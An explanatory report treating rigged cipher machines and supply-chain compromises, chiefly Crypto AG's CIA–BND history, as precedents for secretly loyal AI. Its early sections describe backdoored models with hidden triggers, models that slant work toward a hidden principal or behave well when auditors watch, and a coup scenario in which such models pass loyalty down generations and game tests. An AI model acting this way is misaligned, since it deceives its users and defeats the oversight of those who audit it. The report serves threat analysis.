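# Compromised communications and security products as precedents for secretly loyal AI

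## What is a trusted product that secretly serves a state?

Some products sold to protect communications or run networks have secretly given a government access to their customers. The best-known maker of such products is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. The FBI ran ANOM, an encrypted phone network for criminals. Intruders put unauthorised code into Juniper's firewalls, and Russian intelligence did the same to SolarWinds' network-management software. Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers, has a mathematical weakness that many cryptographers attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, is a suspected case.

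A product's *principal* is the state, company or person whose interests it covertly serves. An AI model could also have a hidden principal, and these older cases are the closest precedents.

### Encryption and backdoors

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can unscramble it. The scrambling procedure, called the algorithm, can be public as long as the key, a number the algorithm uses along with the message, stays secret.

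An eavesdropper who lacks the key can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys but barely slows the legitimate user. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 1996 researchers could break the 40-bit keys then common in exported web browsers within 30 hours on standard hardware. A 64-bit key has 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many possibilities, so the same search would take some 57,000 years at that speed.

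Given these odds, an intelligence service does better to weaken the system before anyone uses it. It can influence a cipher's design so that the search is short for anyone who knows the trick, but the cipher still looks secure to its user. Such a cipher is *readable* by the service. The service can also target the random-number generator that produces the keys. If someone can predict the generator's output, the length of the key no longer helps.

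Both are kinds of *backdoor*, a deliberately placed hidden weakness or access route that lets someone who knows of it bypass a product's protection. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more loosely, requiring only an undocumented way into a computer system, which would cover a test account that an engineer forgot to delete. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, specifies "an intentionally designed vulnerability", which is more useful here because an accusation against a state depends mostly on intent.

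Intent is also the hardest part to establish. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, removed two lines of code that a debugging tool had flagged. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for key generation, and without them affected machines could produce only 32,767 different key pairs. Nobody noticed for about two years, although anyone could read the code. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think it was anything but an honest mistake, but a saboteur could have made the same edit.

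### Four routes into a product

The most thorough route is to own the maker. An intelligence service that controls the company can decide what the product does, who gets the weakened version and what the sales staff tell customers. Crypto AG is the main example, and ANOM is another. The owner does not need to tell the whole workforce. Intelligence services call people *witting* if they know about the covert arrangement and *unwitting* if they don't. According to Gizmodo, most former Crypto AG employees apparently had no idea who controlled the company. The number of witting people matters because any of them could reveal the secret. Schneier and colleagues treat this number as a property of the weakness itself, and consider it better for the saboteur if fewer people must know.

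An intelligence service can also shape a standard, the published specification that many makers follow. The standard for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, includes fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a matching secret that makes the generator's output predictable. Makers who adopt such a standard in good faith build the weakness into their products without any employee knowing. But outside cryptographers can study a public standard, and the flaw weakens security for everyone who uses it, including people the service does not want to expose.

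An attacker can alter a company's product without owning the company or having its consent. The attacker breaks in and changes the code before the product ships, so customers install the backdoor along with software they have good reason to trust. This is a *supply-chain compromise*, an attack that reaches customers through a supplier's product or update, and it happened at SolarWinds and Juniper. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives two reasons why the method works so well: many third-party products run with high privileges on the customer's network, and they communicate often with the vendor to get updates. Customers who blocked those updates would be exposed to the ordinary bugs that the updates fix.

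The last route is legal pressure on the maker. Governments fear that Beijing could order Huawei to help, regardless of what its managers want. Such pressure can be quite open. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) cites the San Bernardino case of 2015, in which a US magistrate judge, at the FBI's request, ordered Apple to break the security of an iPhone.

Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, shows how blurred the line between open and secret access can be. US export rules limited foreign versions of such software to 40-bit keys. To comply while keeping 64-bit keys in its international version, Lotus had the program encrypt 24 of those bits with a key belonging to the NSA and store the result alongside each encrypted message. The NSA could recover those 24 bits at once and had only 40 left to search, while anyone else had to search all 64. Lotus described the scheme in its technical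 documentation and even advertised it, so Schneier and colleagues hesitate to call it surreptitious. They include it anyway because users may have been completely unaware of it. Sweden alone reportedly had 400,000 to 500,000 users.

### What secret loyalty means in an AI model

The products described so far are ordinary software or hardware. Engineers write the instructions or design the circuits, and a sufficiently patient reviewer can examine them. A modern AI model's behaviour depends instead on its *weights*, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that no engineer sets by hand. In *training*, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples,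 to give the model a skill, a manner or a disposition.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that someone who slips poisoned examples into an AI model's training data leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag. The change is spread through the model's weights.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises that paper, makes explicit that someone must have caused this intentionally. A *secret loyalty* is therefore an intentionally instilled and undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal. This definition excludes a model that openly favours its developer under published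 rules, since critics and customers can see that and object. It also excludes a model that picks up bad goals by accident, because it has no principal.

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. One is *activation breadth*, the range of situations that trigger the loyalty. Suppose a foreign ministry has secretly tampered with a popular office assistant. At the narrow end, the assistant misbehaves only when a document contains the string "heron-4471", which the ministry's agents can plant where they like. At the broad end, the assistant needs no password and checks whether each task, such as drafting a tariff memo or shortlisting job candidates, bears on the ministry's interests.

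*Action breadth* is how free the model is to choose what it does. At the narrow end, the assistant always inserts the same faulty line into any login code it writes. At the broad end, it has only the aim of helping the ministry and decides how to do so itself. It might leave an awkward report out of a summary, recommend a weaker supplier, or do nothing because an auditor seems to be watching.

The scales are independent, so a model could wait for a password and then use its own judgement about everything that follows. Terminology varies at the narrow end. Banerjee and Aarne class trigger-and-response tampering as "basic backdoors" and reserve "secret loyalties" for models that scheme without a trigger, whereas Kwon and colleagues put both on one map. At the broad end of the action scale, a secretly loyal model differs in kind from a compromised cipher machine or firewall, because it can choose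 its own behaviour. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains that the attacker who plants a standard backdoor specifies a behaviour, while the attacker who instils a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model.

### Why anyone would want to control a model

Secret control of an AI model becomes more valuable as people delegate more work to it, and they already delegate a lot. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. A principal who controlled a widely used coding model would have a way into many programs without breaking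 into each developer's systems separately. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, including work on the models that will replace them.

That last use matters most in the gravest version of the worry. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state. A coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal is a check on power. If AI systems replace those people, the check depends on whom the systems obey. The paper names three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful capabilities.

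In one scenario for secret loyalty, the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation builds the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Eventually a military buys autonomous systems from this line. It tests them carefully, but the tampering happened several generations earlier, and the systems now try to pass the tests. The company head may not need to control the whole force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others stayed out of the way.

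The argument has many steps, and it assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, deployed in armies as well as offices. It also depends on whether auditors could find the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and training data. They do not say that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than detecting one. They also concede that in April 2025 nobody could easily have put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would have taken a lot of technical work. Automated research would remove that obstacle, because AI would do the work in place of people who might notice the loyalty.

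So a good part of the argument is about how many staff must know about a covert arrangement and how long they keep quiet. The older cases are evidence on both questions, but they match less well on who the principal is. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely principal is an executive inside the AI company, whereas Crypto AG and ANOM served governments.

### What to ask of each case

Three questions make the cases comparable. How long did the compromise stay hidden? How many customers did it reach? What exposed it?

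*Time hidden* runs from the start of the compromise to a stated endpoint, either the first substantiated public suspicion or public confirmation. For Crypto AG, these endpoints are decades apart. Another government's knowledge of the compromise does not end this period. For example, *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (TRT World, 2020) reports the Swiss parliament's finding that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG.

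Measuring *reach* requires three separate counts: the customers who received the product, those who ran the compromised version, and those whom the attacker exploited. These counts can differ enormously because, as CISA observes, attackers often gain first access rather indiscriminately and then pick a few victims for further action. A headline figure for "affected" customers may therefore include people whose data nobody looked at.

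The secret could come out through a leak, a defector, an outside researcher, a customer's security team or the principal's decision to go public. How it came out may be the most useful of the three questions for AI, because the answer affects which kinds of checking are worth paying for.

Evidence that a product secretly serves a state comes in three grades. *Suspicion* means that someone can point to a motive, an opportunity or a pattern. *Technical demonstration* means that someone has shown, in a way others can repeat, that a weakness exists or that the design allows one. *Confirmation* means that the responsible party has admitted the arrangement, or that its own records, a court or an official inquiry have established it.

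Cryptographers showed that whoever picked the constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret key to its output, but they could not show from the mathematics alone that anyone had. Both NIST and the security company RSA, which used the generator in its products, said they had known of no backdoor.

Official accusations need the same care. CISA's guide states as fact that a foreign intelligence service was using Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor based overseas, to spy, and that US government customers had to remove its products. The guide offers no evidence and does not specify whether the company knew, so the claim is still a suspicion, however well informed the agency may be.

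## How did the CIA and BND sell cipher machines that they could read?

Crypto AG is unusually well documented because its secret owners wrote histories of it. In 2004 the CIA finished a 96-page account of the operation, codenamed THESAURUS and later RUBICON. Veterans of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, then recorded their own version because they thought the CIA's was inaccurate. Journalists obtained both and published their findings in February 2020. Much of the technical detail comes from Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, an online history by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who advised the journalists on the machines.

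The CIA and BND's ownership of Crypto AG and their rigging of its machines count as confirmed. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, got a copy of the CIA history from Swiss intelligence. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the history as authentic but finds it often imprecise about Switzerland and wrong on some details. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* calls the American and German files self-congratulatory but finds the agreement between them persuasive because the two services wrote in opposition to each other. The exact percentages are less certain, since only the agencies could count what they had read.

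### From a friendship to a contract

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded Crypto AG, became rich during the Second World War by licensing a compact field cipher machine, the M-209, to the US Army. After the war many governments used Hagelin equipment, and American codebreakers could read most of their traffic. The codebreakers expected to lose this access with his next model, the CX-52, whose wheels moved irregularly. In 1952 Hagelin sent a nearly finished prototype to Washington, and none of their methods for breaking Hagelin machines worked on it.

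William Friedman, a leading US codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, had already proposed that Hagelin sell his strong machines only where Washington approved, sell everyone else machines the US could read, and receive $700,000 in compensation. Dover and Aldrich date the resulting "gentleman's agreement" to a dinner at Washington's Cosmos Club in 1951. According to Crypto Museum, however, American officials twice turned the proposal down because they did not trust Hagelin, and he went home and behaved as if they had accepted, passing on details about his customers. The two sides went over the terms again in 1953, 1955 and 1957, but never put them in writing.

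The Americans could also threaten to dump their large stocks of surplus M-209s on the market, which could have ruined Hagelin. Even so, he did not always comply. In 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he quietly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

The CIA replaced the understanding with a written licence on 10 November 1960. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and an attached chart listed what he could sell to other countries. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. From 1963 the CIA also paid $10,000 a year towards sales efforts in countries that might never be profitable, but where the NSA wanted governments to use exploitable equipment. Hagelin persuaded Brazil to swap machines that were unbreakable in principle for a model whose messages could be read.

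Until the mid-1960s, the Americans mostly kept good machines away from certain buyers. The industry then began moving to electronics, in which Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience, and the NSA designed the cryptographic part of the company's first electronic machine. The agencies could now place exploitable machines anywhere in the world, a benefit they had not expected when they signed the licence.

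### How the buyers stayed hidden

By 1967 Hagelin was in his seventies, and French and German intelligence wanted to buy him out together. The Americans would accept the Germans as partners but not the French. The CIA and the BND each bought half, for a total of 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million by Crypto Museum's estimate. Siemens, the German electronics company, was supposed to be the formal owner but backed out in December 1969. According to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), the German government stepped in, and Horst Ehmke, the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, eagerly accepted the opportunity.

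Hagelin's own tax arrangements made the purchase easier to hide. A Liechtenstein entity called AEH had owned Crypto AG since the early 1950s, and its ownership took the form of bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. A Liechtenstein law firm, Marxer and Goop, fronted for the real owner and deflected questions by pointing out that lawyers do not discuss their clients. Crypto Museum sets out how the shares changed hands in June 1970:

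1. On 1 June a German federal property office, which the BND often used as cover, secretly transferred the money to a trustee company in Munich, Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft.
2. On 2 June the trustee bought the rights to AEH from Hagelin's private foundation.
3. A shell entity belonging to the law firm remained AEH's owner on paper. It issued the trustee with a transfer form that had a blank space for the next owner's name.
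4. The trustee passed the form to the property office, which passed it to the BND. The sale was complete on 4 June.
5. On 12 June the BND signed a memorandum with the CIA and handed over half of the shares.

So the lawyers thought the buyer was the trustee, and the trustee thought the buyer was the property office. Neither knew that the BND and the CIA were involved.

Siemens supplied an advisory board that helped Crypto AG with new products, and it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone questioned the ownership. This cover story was believable because Siemens people really were advising the company. The BND could also influence designs through these advisers, and managers could tell curious engineers that an unfamiliar algorithm came from the Siemens consultants. Dobson reports that Siemens received a 5% licence fee in return, and that its representative on the board got a monthly stipend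 and an annual bonus.

At first, very few people at Crypto AG knew about the deal with the CIA and BND. Dobson counts three: Hagelin, his son Bo and the general manager, Sture Nyberg. But Crypto Museum says Hagelin and the agencies kept the deal from Bo, whom the CIA thought capable of exposing it.

In 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned Crypto AG staff and directors about who owned the company, but could trace ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. According to GPDel, Swiss foreign intelligence already knew that foreign services were behind the firm, but told the police that it had no evidence of this.

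### How a cipher can look secure and still be readable

Most cipher machines of this period used the key to produce a long stream of seemingly random symbols, which they combined with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it to recover the message. The message was safe as long as nobody else could predict the stream.

The mechanical CX-52 was strong if its operator set it up well, but with some settings its key stream repeated after a short cycle, and the NSA could break it. When the CIA revised Hagelin's licence in 1963, the two agencies agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different accounts of how to operate the machine securely, so a clerk who followed the manual exactly could be weakening his own government's encryption.

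Something similar may have left a physical trace. In 1982 the Swiss army's signals office obtained a neighbouring country's Crypto AG machine, and the next year it reported that the machine's circuit did not match the description in the user manual. The office could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

Peter Jenks, an NSA cryptologist, found a way to build the weakness into the machine itself. He lengthened the CX-52's cycle, which looked like an improvement, but made the wheels move in a pattern he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the new model, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

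Jenks then did the same with the shift register, the central component of the new electronic machines. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, the circuit outputs the leftmost digit and moves the others one place to the left. It then fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the digits that were in certain chosen cells before the move, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

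For example, a four-cell register might start as 1000 and always fill the gap with the sum of the two leftmost digits. Its output would be 100010011010111, repeated. Those fifteen digits might look random on their own, but someone who knows the wiring can calculate all the rest from any four consecutive digits. They can often get those four by guessing part of a message, such as a standard opening, and subtracting it from the intercepted text.

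Real machines were harder to break. A register of *n* cells can run for up to 2^*n* − 1 steps before it repeats, and designers combined several registers so that no such simple rule linked the output digits. But the way the registers are combined can also hide a weakness. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), a study based largely on Dutch intelligence sources, reports that codebreakers commonly used correlation attacks. Suppose a machine mixes three registers of 20 cells each. Trying every combination of starting positions takes 2^60 attempts, about a billion billion. If the output agrees with each register slightly more often than it would by chance, a codebreaker can test the registers one at a time, which takes only about three million attempts. This technique became public only in the late 1980s, so few customers in the 1970s would have known to check for this weakness.

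Crypto AG's first machine of this kind was the H-460 of 1970. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, Jenks arranged the machine's registers so that the output appeared random but was more or less predictable to the NSA. After Italy and Egypt complained about the cipher, the company refitted the machines in 1977 with stronger logic that differed from country to country. The NSA could still read their traffic, though doing so took more computing. The change did give buyers some protection, because a customer could no longer use its own machine to decipher a neighbour's traffic.

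In the HC-500 series that followed, the NSA's algorithm ran as software on a Motorola microprocessor, so Crypto AG could change the cipher by replacing a few memory chips. Motorola developed this part at the request of Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company that also sent NSA experts to advise Crypto AG. Motorola's chief executive knew that the CIA and NSA supplied the designs, but believed that Siemens owned the Swiss firm. Around 1980, the CIA and BND also placed Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who knew about the operation, inside Crypto AG. His 1981 replacement algorithm withstood an advanced attack by someone who already knew part of a message, but the agencies could exploit it as easily as the previous one.

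Crypto AG kept secure versions for favoured customers, and the owners argued about who should get them. At first all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland qualified. The BND wanted to protect its allies, while the NSA preferred to sell everyone equipment it could read. Over the years Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, Portugal and even Belgium lost access to the secure versions.

According to Dover and Aldrich, the machines produced weaker ciphers, sometimes with shorter keys, than the buyers expected. They reject the popular story, which Wayne Madsen told in *CovertAction Quarterly* in 1998, that the machines sent their secret key along with each message. Crypto Museum agrees, except in the case of the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that hid its key in the synchronising signal at the start of each transmission. For all the other machines, the agencies had to intercept the traffic and break the ciphers.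 The NSA had Cray supercomputers for this. Its German counterpart could not afford one until 1985 and relied on cleverer programming until then.

### Who else could read the traffic

Anyone who learns how a weakened cipher of this kind works and has enough computing power can break it. The BND shared the algorithms with partners in Maximator, a European alliance whose existence Jacobs made public in 2020. Denmark started the alliance in 1976 with Sweden and Germany, the Netherlands joined in 1978, and France followed in 1985. The members pooled intercepted messages and exchanged descriptions of the weakened algorithms, but each country was expected to work out its own way of exploiting them. A BND document suggests that the partners learned the cryptographic details without being told who owned Crypto AG.

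The knowledge spread further during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's navy and diplomats used HC-500 machines, whose messages the British codebreaking agency GCHQ could not read. A Dutch source told Jacobs that a specialist from the Netherlands travelled to Britain and explained how the machines worked, but left GCHQ to work out how to break the encryption. A BND veteran was sure that the British got the method from the Americans. Both accounts may be true.

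Adversaries probably read some of the traffic as well. Cuba appears to have broken at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and it shared its analysis and software with East Germany's Stasi in 1988. Dover and Aldrich, citing BND veterans and a KGB defector, say the Soviet Union also benefited. They write that the CIA still did not know in 2005 what the Russians had been able to do with Crypto AG machines.

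### What the agencies read

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of all the cipher messages it intercepted, according to the CIA history as given by Crypto Museum. The agency estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been about 29% or less. The figures for individual machines around 1980 are better evidence of the rigging. The NSA could read 50% of the traffic from the CX-52 and 82% from older mechanical Hagelin machines. It could read 96% of the traffic from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, but only about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control. The agencies may have tried less hard with Gretag, but a gap that wide is difficult to explain without the tampering.

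The best intelligence came from Iran's messages. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 of them, 80–90% of the country's traffic. Bobby Ray Inman, who headed the NSA during the Tehran hostage crisis of 1979–81, recalled that the agency could answer President Carter's questions on Iranian thinking about 85% of the time. Dover and Aldrich also report that the Americans read Egypt's messages to other Arab states during the Camp David peace talks of 1978.

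Some of the intelligence credited to Crypto AG machines may have come from other sources. After an Iranian team murdered the former prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar near Paris in 1991, intercepted messages pointed to Tehran. According to a BND account, the messages came from Crypto AG machines, but Jacobs's Dutch source, who was closely involved, says the Iranians had used a manual cipher. Jacobs notes that most of the people who wrote the agencies' histories had not worked closely on the cryptography. The operation also missed the Soviet Union and China, the main Cold War opponents, because neither bought from Crypto AG.

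For years the victims funded the operation by buying the machines. Crypto AG's turnover more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and around 1980 it had a cash reserve of about $20 million. The BND spent part of its share of the profits on other operations.

### How many countries?

Published counts run from about 60 countries to more than 120, mainly because they measure different things.

| Number of countries | What the number counts | Source |
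| --- | --- | --- |
| 62, plus the United Nations | Targets named in the CIA and BND documents | Crypto Museum |
| Almost 75 | Countries whose messages the Dutch codebreakers claim to have deciphered, on any equipment | Jacobs |
| More than 100 | Buyers of compromised devices from the 1970s on, apparently including other makers' devices | Jacobs |
| More than 120 | Buyers of Crypto AG machines, with no distinction between secure and readable ones | Dover and Aldrich |

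The highest figure therefore measures how many states received the product, and the figure of about 100 comes closest to the number that ran a compromised version. The 62 named targets come closest to the number exploited, but this count is rough because Crypto Museum thinks the real list was longer, and an agency can target a country without managing to read its messages. SWI swissinfo.ch describes over 100 countries as "targeted", which doesn't distinguish states that ran a compromised version from those that were exploited.

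Estimates of Crypto AG's market share vary less. Jacobs puts it at 70–80% in the non-communist world, and Crypto Museum puts it at 80–90% of the world market for cipher equipment in the 1970s.

### Controlling the competition

Dissatisfied customers could switch to another supplier, so the agencies tried to gain influence over other suppliers too. BND sources told Crypto Museum that Western services visited new manufacturers and offered help with algorithms and export licences, but only to firms that would make products whose encrypted messages the services could read.

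Crypto Museum, drawing on the CIA and BND documents, lists three companies as owned outright: Crypto AG, its Swiss rival Omnisec and one unnamed company. It lists another fourteen as controlled to some degree: ANT, Datotek, Hagenuk, Mils Electronic, Motorola, Nixdorf, Olympia, Philips, Rohde & Schwarz, Siemens, Telefunken, Telemit, Transvertex and TST Timmann. "Control" here includes very different cases. At TST Timmann, a small firm near Munich, the owner agreed to cooperate at once, but the BND still planted an engineer there, who wrote the algorithms for several years. At Mils, an Austrian firm, it is unclear how much the agencies could change, because most of its equipment used a method that is unbreakable when used correctly.

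The Philips case has the most technical detail. In the late 1970s the Dutch company built a secure machine for NATO called Aroflex, and worked with Dutch codebreakers on a weaker commercial version. According to Jacobs, breaking the weaker version meant finding the solvable system among some 17 million systems of equations, each with 150 equations in roughly 110 unknowns. General-purpose computers of the time could not do this, so Philips designed a special chip. A device built from these chips could solve one system in 150 steps at a million steps per second, which works out to about 42 minutes for the whole search. The Dutch sold this device to the Americans and to their Maximator partners. Philips later made another rigged version for Turkey, a NATO ally, at the request of the United States.

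Gretag was the main exception. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, did not want to work with the agencies, and the chemical company that took over the firm after his death refused to sell it. Gretag sold secure machines to the same kinds of governments as Crypto AG did, and a BND officer later called it the biggest danger to the operation. The agencies responded by cutting Crypto AG's prices and running smear campaigns against Gretag's products.

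In 1991 the American telecom company AT&T bought Gretag after pressure from the CIA, which wanted access to the encryption of SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks. Just before the takeover, Gretag had sold its SWIFT encryption business to Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned Omnisec.

RanData, an Australian firm, also stayed independent. In 1987, Crypto AG was about to enter a joint venture with it when the CIA discovered that nobody could read messages encrypted with RanData's equipment and ordered the chief executive to cancel the deal.

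### The BND leaves and the CIA sells

By the early 1990s the partnership was under strain. Crypto AG had stopped making reliable profits and would soon need money from its owners, which was a bigger problem for the BND than for the CIA. The risk of exposure had also grown after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992. Dobson gives more weight to strategy, because reading Italian and Greek messages conflicted with a reunited Germany's efforts to build closer ties with its European partners.

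In December 1993 the two services agreed on terms for the CIA to buy the German shares. The CIA paid $12 million in advance and the balance after a trustee valued the shares at $17.1 million. It took them over on 30 June 1994 and became the sole owner. The agreement entitled the Germans to a continued share of the intelligence, and by the CIA's account they received it. But a BND officer recalled that the Americans began to "improve" some of the algorithms, and that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them without Swedish help.

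The CIA kept the company for more than twenty years after that, while its value declined. Strong public encryption standards became widely available, most encryption moved into software, and new kinds of communication were harder to intercept. In January 2018 Crypto AG's managers took over the Swiss domestic business, and the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the international product portfolio for an undisclosed sum, possibly without knowing that he was buying from the CIA. The old company went into liquidation the following year.

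## Why did Crypto AG keep its customers despite repeated warnings?

Customers began finding weaknesses in Crypto AG's ciphers in the mid-1970s, but the company kept selling cipher machines until 2018. One reason is that a weak cipher looks like a mistake, so a customer who found one would ask for a repair. The company would then supply a new cipher that stopped the customer's attack but not the NSA's. Employees who repaired ciphers properly and people who talked about the company's ownership were a greater threat to the operation.

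### Complaints and repairs in the 1970s

By 1974 Austria and Yugoslavia had found a weakness that German codebreakers had put in the MCC-314, a machine for encrypting bulk traffic. Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research and development, fixed it, according to Crypto Museum. When Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460 in 1976, Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, charmed both into accepting refitted machines whose messages could still be read. Wagner had come from Siemens with no background in cryptography, and the NSA had given him technical training for the job.

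Egypt complained again in 1978, this time about the T-450, a related device for teleprinters. Dave Frasier of the NSA designed a stronger replacement cipher that the agency could still break. Jürg Spörndli, an unwitting Crypto AG engineer, had meanwhile designed one that it could not. After an internal dispute, Egypt got the NSA's version. In Yugoslavia, the agency acted too late. Two unwitting Crypto AG employees visited Belgrade in November 1978, and their hosts showed them how to break the MCC-314. The following month, two NSA people flew to Frankfurt with a fix that would have kept the messages readable to the agency, but they learned that Crypto AG's engineers had already given Yugoslavia their own.

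Frutiger caused more trouble than any customer. After the Syrian army found that its CSE-280 voice encryptors were weak, he replaced the cipher with a secure one. In late 1976 the NSA learned of the change and found that it could no longer read the Syrian traffic. Wagner fired Frutiger on 10 March 1977. The NSA and CIA had opposed the dismissal because an angry former employee could expose the operation, and they tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

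In February 2020 Frutiger gave a Swiss newspaper a different account, saying he had been fully aware of the operation, had worked with the CIA and NSA, and had resigned because his conscience troubled him. Minutes of a meeting at Motorola in August 1975 list him alongside an NSA officer and a CIA officer, who attended as staff of the cover company Intercom Associates. Crypto Museum thinks this supports his claim. But the minutes show only that he met them, and repairing ciphers the agencies had weakened is odd behaviour for a willing partner, unless he had changed his mind by then.

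GPDel found that in 1977 he went to the Swiss federal police through army officers he knew from military service. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and ordered weaknesses in the machines it exported. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 the office proposed obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. This took until 1982, and by then the police chief had shelved the idea of a criminal investigation. The office's finding in 1983 was inconclusive. It then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used and had no resources left for the police's question.

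### The HC-500 and the Argentine navy

In February 1979 Spörndli found a serious flaw in the HC-500 series, the company's new flagship. Anyone who had 100 characters of a message in both plain and encrypted form could break the cipher. This was a realistic attack because governments sometimes publish documents their embassies have sent in code. Crypto AG had sold more than 1,700 of these machines in two years. Peter Jenks of the NSA had meant the cipher to last at least twenty years. Frasier designed a repair, but on the portable model it required a skilled engineer to solder three new memory chips onto each processor board.

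That June the Argentine navy discovered the weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military rulers were then killing prisoners by throwing them out of aircraft, and Wagner feared he would be next. He immediately offered the NSA's repair, and the navy accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, though, the Argentines really wanted the ability to attack their neighbours' machines and a promise that Crypto AG would not tell the neighbours about the flaw, so they had a good reason to keep quiet about it themselves.

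Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom Wagner had hired in early 1978, then broke the repaired HC-500 cipher as well. She also designed a data encryptor, the HC-740, that the NSA could not break. The NSA quickly developed a chip that would make its output readable, but production was too far along, and the factory completed 50 secure units. The agencies allowed the sale of these units because the intended buyers were banks.

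By mid-1979 the people who knew how to build the hidden weaknesses were gone. Jenks had left the NSA and Frasier had taken his own life. At Crypto AG, the owners had replaced Frutiger with an engineer from Siemens who knew the secret. He could not cope with angry customers, suspicious colleagues and the secrecy. He began to drink heavily and eventually lost the job.

### The mathematician who answered complaints

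Swedish intelligence then helped the owners find Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor of mathematics. He became a scientific adviser reporting directly to the chief executive, rather than head of research, and both engineers and customers respected him as an academic. He re-engineered his colleagues' unbreakable ciphers so that the agencies could break them, and found explaining the changes to those colleagues the hardest part of his work. He also dealt with complaints.

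When customers complained, Widman admitted that the HC-500 cipher had weaknesses, said it dated from before his time and told them he would now fix it. This was true, but the fix was his 1981 cipher, which the agencies could still read. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, historians at the University of Warwick, describe the same pattern across the company's customers, with replacement machines that were no more secure but usually settled the customers' worries.

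Chile complained about its ciphers and threatened to buy from Datotek, another manufacturer. Widman, knowing the NSA would back him up, replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He also promised Chile a more secure cipher of its own, and Chile stayed with Crypto AG.

Widman's most difficult case was Argentina after the Falklands War. On 3 April 1982, the day after the invasion, Ted Rowlands, a former Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentine telegrams for years. After the war the Argentines learned that American and British intelligence had broken their systems, and they ordered Widman to Buenos Aires. Argentina had also been using two inherently insecure analogue voice scramblers, one from Datotek and one from Crypto AG. According to Crypto Museum, Widman bluffed by conceding that the enemy had broken these but insisting that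 nobody had broken the digital HC-500. After a long argument the Argentines believed him and kept buying from Crypto AG.

Widman did not always manage to reassure customers. Egypt kept complaining, but when he asked for details, the Egyptians criticised design features that had nothing to do with security, and he concluded that they were guessing. They still switched to the Austrian firm Mils Electronic, unaware that German intelligence had some control over that company too.

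### The secret becomes half-public

Until 1982 the warnings had mostly stayed between the company, its customers and the police. That year the American journalist James Bamford published a book about the NSA. It drew on letters between Boris Hagelin and William Friedman, which Friedman had left to a library in Virginia. The NSA removed sensitive papers from the library. With Hagelin's consent, the CIA searched his study in Switzerland and took everything that connected him to Friedman or American intelligence.

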